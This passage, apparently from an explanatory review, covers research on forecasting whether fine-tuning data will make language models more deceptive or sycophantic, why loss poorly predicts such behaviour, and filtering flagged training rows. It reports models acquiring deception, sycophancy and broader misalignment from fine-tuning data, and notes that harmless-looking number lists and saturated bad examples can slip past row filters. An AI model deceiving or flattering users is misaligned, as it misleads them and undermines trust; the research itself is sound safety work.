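Facts in real sources such as Wikipedia appear at many different frequencies and have different thresholds, so Gu's group expects jumps to be less visible there. Averaging many small jumps at different doses gives a smooth curve, so a mixing law can predict the loss on Wikipedia well even if the model never learns some of its facts. The thresholds are also another reason for doubt about the code sweeps, most of which used small models, because an ability that doesn't respond to any dose in a small model may respond strongly in a large one.

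### Why predicted loss is not predicted behavior

Researchers measure loss on existing text, but they measure refusal or deception from answers the model writes. A large change in behavior can leave the loss almost unchanged. Suppose a reply has 300 tokens and the first determines whether it is a refusal. If training raises the chance of a refusal from 10% to 50%, the loss on the first token of a refusing reply falls from −ln 0.1 = 2.30 to −ln 0.5 = 0.69. If the loss on the other tokens stays the same, the average loss per token falls by only 0.005, far less than the error of any law in Dai and Zheng's comparison.

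A low loss on deceptive text doesn't mean a model will deceive, because the model may just be good at recognizing such text. A model's behavior also depends on how people use it, as Kaplan's tests with and without reasoning showed.

Even for ordinary abilities, the mixture with the lowest loss isn't always the best one. Shukor and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, the first on the mixture with the lowest predicted loss over the training domains and the second on the mixture with the lowest predicted loss on OpenHermes, a small set of high-quality examples. The first model had the lower average loss on the training domains, but it scored 32% on MMLU, while the second scored 37%.

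Li, Gu and Zhang therefore added a second formula, which predicts the score on each benchmark from losses on more than 200 sets of text. It was accurate on 14 benchmarks, but these test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, not refusal or deception. Liu and colleagues compared existing models and found that scale predicts some scores poorly. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, performance seemed to fall and then rise with scale.

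### Forecasting misalignment from the data

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict behavior without a formula for loss. (The first author is not the Chen of *Aioli*.) Given a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a failure mode, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), a forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning will make the failure clearly more common. To have correct answers to compare with the forecasts, the group fine-tuned 17 models on many of 32 datasets and tested them for 16 failure modes. An increase counted only if it was statistically significant and larger than the model's usual drift after harmless fine-tuning.

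The forecaster sees a definition of the failure mode, ten sample test questions, examples from the dataset and a description of the model, including how often it fails before fine-tuning. The group's own system splits the task up. One language model searches the dataset and reports any harmful patterns. Another reads the report and scores how consistently the data push toward the failure in question. A logistic regression then combines four numbers:

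- the score for this failure mode
- the highest score for any failure mode
- how often this failure mode emerged in the training cases
- how often the model failed in this way before fine-tuning

The group tested the system on 426 cases that used datasets it had not seen and five models stronger than any in its training cases. The failure emerged in 95 of them. Given one random case with the failure and one without, the system assigns a higher probability to the case with the failure 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Leading language models that forecast directly from a prompt scored between 48% and 65% on this measure, and an open model fine-tuned for the task scored 68%.

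OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came close, with 78.5%, when the group gave it the same four numbers. It ranked the cases well, but its probabilities were less accurate than those of the group's system. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (0 or 1), was 0.206, worse than the system's 0.134 and worse than the 0.173 a forecaster would get by always answering 22%, the actual frequency.

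The system also beat language models that were given data on how weaker models behaved after fine-tuning on the same data. The language models may have made poor use of those results, so this doesn't prove that reading data is better than running small experiments.

Half of the datasets came from a dose series, in which the group mixed examples of a failure into ordinary fine-tuning data at 10, 25 and 50%, with clean versions as controls. The test part of the series covered only sycophancy, on two to four models per dataset, and failures became only slightly more common as the dose rose. The forecasts were about equally accurate across doses, but this is weak evidence about whether the system could locate a threshold.

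### Removing the flagged examples

Chen, Lee and colleagues also used the forecasts to clean datasets. A language model reads each training example together with the forecast and removes the example if it shows the predicted failure. The system then makes a new forecast and repeats the process until no failure mode looks riskier than it does for harmless data.

They used the forecasts to filter 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset, that had already passed content moderation. On multiple-choice tests, models fine-tuned on the remaining rows showed the smallest increase in misalignment for all four models, tied in one case with a filter that didn't use the forecasts. But the results were mixed when they compared this method with removing the same number of rows at random.

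The benefit was also unclear in longer conversations, where an automated auditor tried to draw out bad behavior from GPT-4.1. The misalignment score rose by 0.09 with forecast-based filtering and by 0.13 with no filtering, with overlapping error bars. The group suggests this may be because the forecasts describe whole datasets while the filter is applied to single rows, and because the system learned only from multiple-choice results.

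Judging examples one at a time can fail when they interact. For example, nothing in the harmless number lists that brought out the German-speaking habit would have led a filter to remove them.

Saturation causes a different problem. A filter that removed a random 90% of Paulo and colleagues' 5,900 pieces of bad career advice would leave 590, about twice the number that was enough for the full effect. Chen, Lee and colleagues tested the filter on a labeled mixture of good and bad rows and found that the forecasts helped it catch more of the bad ones, but that test didn't measure whether the rows it missed were enough to change a model.
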